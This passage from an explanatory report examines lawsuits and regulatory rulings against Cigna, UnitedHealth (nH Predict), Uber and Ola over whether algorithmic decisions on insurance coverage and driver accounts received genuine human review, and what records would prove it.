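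The case is moving slowly. The patients and Cigna agreed to reuse the document searches from a similar lawsuit in Connecticut, and by late August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Three of the six named plaintiffs remained after the 2025 ruling, and one of them left under the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August. The two sides proposed 29 October as the date for the patients to ask to represent everyone in the same position, and January 2027 for Cigna's answer. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027.

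### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns people with private Medicare plans who go into a nursing facility after a hospital stay. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages their care with software called nH Predict, which uses the records of similar patients to estimate how long someone will stay, how much therapy they will need and where they will probably go next. The plaintiffs, including the estates of patients who have died, allege that UnitedHealth used these predictions in place of doctors to cut off coverage.

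UnitedHealth Group denies this in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). According to the memorandum, about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not deny it. It says that only the medical directors, about 122 doctors, can deny care, and that they do so after reviewing the patient's clinical information against Medicare's criteria, without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators do use the software to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs to be in the facility.

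That last use makes the evidence harder to interpret. A denial can only follow a review, and nH Predict helps set the review date, so coverage would often end on or near the predicted discharge date even if doctors ignored the prediction. An analyst could not conclude from this pattern alone that the doctors had followed the software. It would be more revealing to count how many patients kept their coverage across all reviews held around that date. An even better record would show whether the doctor could see the prediction, which clinical notes the doctor opened, and the reasons for the decision in that patient's case.

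A judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The contract claims survived because UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the lawsuit is now about the company's written promise of human review.

In March 2026 a magistrate judge settled a long dispute over which documents the company had to disclose. The table summarises the *Order* (2026) of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota.

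| Subject | UnitedHealth must disclose | The court refused |
|---|---|---|
| The software | Documents on its purpose, design and use, and the names of those who developed it | Its source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
| Policies and training | Those for nursing-facility claims, from January 2017 | Those for two other kinds of facility |
| Staff | Performance, pay and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations | The same for every naviHealth employee |
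| Oversight | The AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict, and its members' names | Nothing |
| Investigations | Government investigations of AI in these decisions | Internal investigations |
| Individual decisions | The coordinators and medical directors involved in ending coverage for 300 members | The same for everyone in the proposed class |
| Money | Documents on the savings expected from buying naviHealth | The group's overall value and profits |

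UnitedHealth argued for a start date of July 2019, when it began using nH Predict for these members, on the grounds that nothing earlier was relevant. The court disagreed because a change in how staff worked, or in how the company rewarded and disciplined them, could itself be evidence. It cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it started using naviHealth and nH Predict. UnitedHealth started using the company and its software together, so the increase doesn't reveal which of them caused it. A firm about to introduce AI should therefore keep its records of how people decided cases before, because it will need a baseline to explain any later rise in refusals.

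The company had also identified only the medical directors who reviewed the named plaintiffs' cases. The court called this insufficient but accepted that a full list would include thousands of people, so it limited the requirement to a sample of 300 members. The plaintiffs will be able to trace the decisions in that sample to the people behind them.

UnitedHealth first had 21 days to comply. The court extended the deadline to 29 April (Hilton, 2026, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs*) and granted another short extension in May. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December to ask to represent the whole class, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

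### Uber's risk team

Dutch courts have ruled on whether claimed human review was real. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Its software flagged the suspected fraud, and two employees on its risk team had to agree before Uber closed an account. In 2021 a court in Amsterdam accepted this as human intervention because the two employees made the final decision, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*.

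In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that ruling for three of the four drivers. The judges wanted to know what the two employees had actually done. *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, explains that Uber's internal protocols told them to look at facts beyond the software's information. But Uber didn't explain how the employees had influenced these decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or given them a chance to respond.

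The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the Kraków-based team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and then decided whether to make it permanent. It concluded that Uber had not shown the team's work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", as translated in WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Drivers' campaigners, whose account appears in the AI Incident Database, also quote the point that Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the employees had.

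Requiring two people to agree did not help Uber. If both see the same flag on the same screen and neither records any reasons, the second person adds very little. For each driver, Uber could have produced the names and training of the two employees, the trip data they opened and the facts that persuaded them. Figures for the whole team would also have helped. For example, it would be hard to call the team's work symbolic if it had cleared 150 of 1,000 drivers the software flagged.

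The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber stated that it had held a personal interview with this driver before closing the account, and the driver didn't dispute it. Because of the interview, the court found it plausible that a person had really intervened, which the general protocols had not been enough to show.

### Ola and the right to an explanation

Ola, another ride-hailing company, used software to score the likelihood that a driver was committing fraud, to profile drivers' earnings and to deduct money for rides it considered invalid. In 2021 the lower court found that the deductions from one driver's earnings were entirely automated, according to the UK Human Rights Blog (2021). It treated the other systems differently because the drivers hadn't proved that these affected them significantly enough. EU Law Analysis (2021) discusses the judgment system by system. On appeal in 2023,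 the judges applied the same standard as in Uber's case and ruled that Ola had wrongly refused the drivers' requests for information about the fraud score and the earnings profile.

Proof of human review can affect whether a person is owed an explanation, as well as whether the decision is lawful. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), Metikoš (2023) points out that the court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. Drivers subject to such decisions could demand to know which factors the software considered and roughly how it weighed them, and the companies could not withhold everything as a trade secret. The Uber driver who had been interviewed got no such explanation. Metikoš criticises this result because people may need an explanation just as much when a human makes the final decision but relies heavily on an algorithm. Austria's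 data protection regulator took a broader view of the right in 2020.

Companies therefore have a second reason to claim human review, as do drivers to challenge that claim. Refusing to explain can also be expensive. In October 2023 the court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply with the April ruling, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

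### The 2026 fine

The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber €824,990,000, in a decision it published on 21 August 2026. The case began with a complaint to the French regulator on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software deactivated accounts with no human involvement. Drivers flagged for suspected fraud were suspended temporarily, and those with persistently low ratings were removed permanently, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. The authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the profiling.

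Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026) reported that Uber strongly disagrees with the decision and has filed an appeal. The fine covers some of the same years as the court case but seems to concern different steps. The risk team in Kraków decided on permanent closures for fraud, while the authority objected to automatic suspensions and to removals for low ratings. A company can have real reviewers for permanent closures but none for the suspensions that come before them, when drivers have already lost their income.

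If the authority is right, better records would not have changed the result, because there was no review to record. Uber would have needed someone to check the flags before the software acted, or a way to meet the GDPR's conditions for automated decisions.

### Evidence that helped a firm

Evidence helped a company at three points in these cases. One is the interview with the fourth Uber driver, and another is in the table of UnitedHealth's disclosures. The plaintiffs requested documents about two other kinds of facility, rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals. UnitedHealth produced a sworn declaration that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for either, the plaintiffs offered nothing to contradict it, and the court refused the request.

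The third comes from the Cigna case. The judge found that three of the original six plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, so they dropped out. They included Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the lawsuit is still named. Cigna had supported its argument with an affidavit from its own Dr Julie Kessel, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

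All three were narrow factual points about whether a person or a piece of software had taken part in a particular case. None involved a court reading a reviewer's reasons and finding the judgement sound. UnitedHealth also swore that its doctors don't rely on nH Predict, but it still had to disclose how they work because the plaintiffs dispute that claim. Such narrow points are easy to prepare for, since a firm that logs which AI system was used in each case can quickly rule out the others.

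### Three different failures

A firm can fail because nobody reviewed the output, because the review was only nominal, or because it can't show what the reviewer did. The first and third failures can lead to the same outcome, although their remedies are quite different. The court treated the cases of three Uber drivers as if no person had been involved, although two employees may well have studied the drivers' accounts for an hour.

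| Failure | Example | What old records can still do | What the firm has to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | Purolea's AI-written procedures | Identify the outputs that someone should now check | Add a competent reviewer, or automate openly where the law allows |
| Nominal review | The red candidates | Show how many cases had only a glance | Give reviewers fewer cases or more time, and make sure they open the low-scoring ones |
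| Review that the firm couldn't show | Uber's risk team in Kraków | Supply fragments, such as emails, access logs or notes of calls | Record each review as it happens |

Firms are most likely to choose the wrong remedy when a review is nominal. If the employer in the ICO's example only added a compulsory reason box, the manager would type "not a strong fit" 260 times, and the decisions would still be automated despite the extra records.

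The two insurers don't belong in the table yet, because their opponents allege that the reviews were nominal or never happened, while the companies say qualified doctors carried out real reviews.
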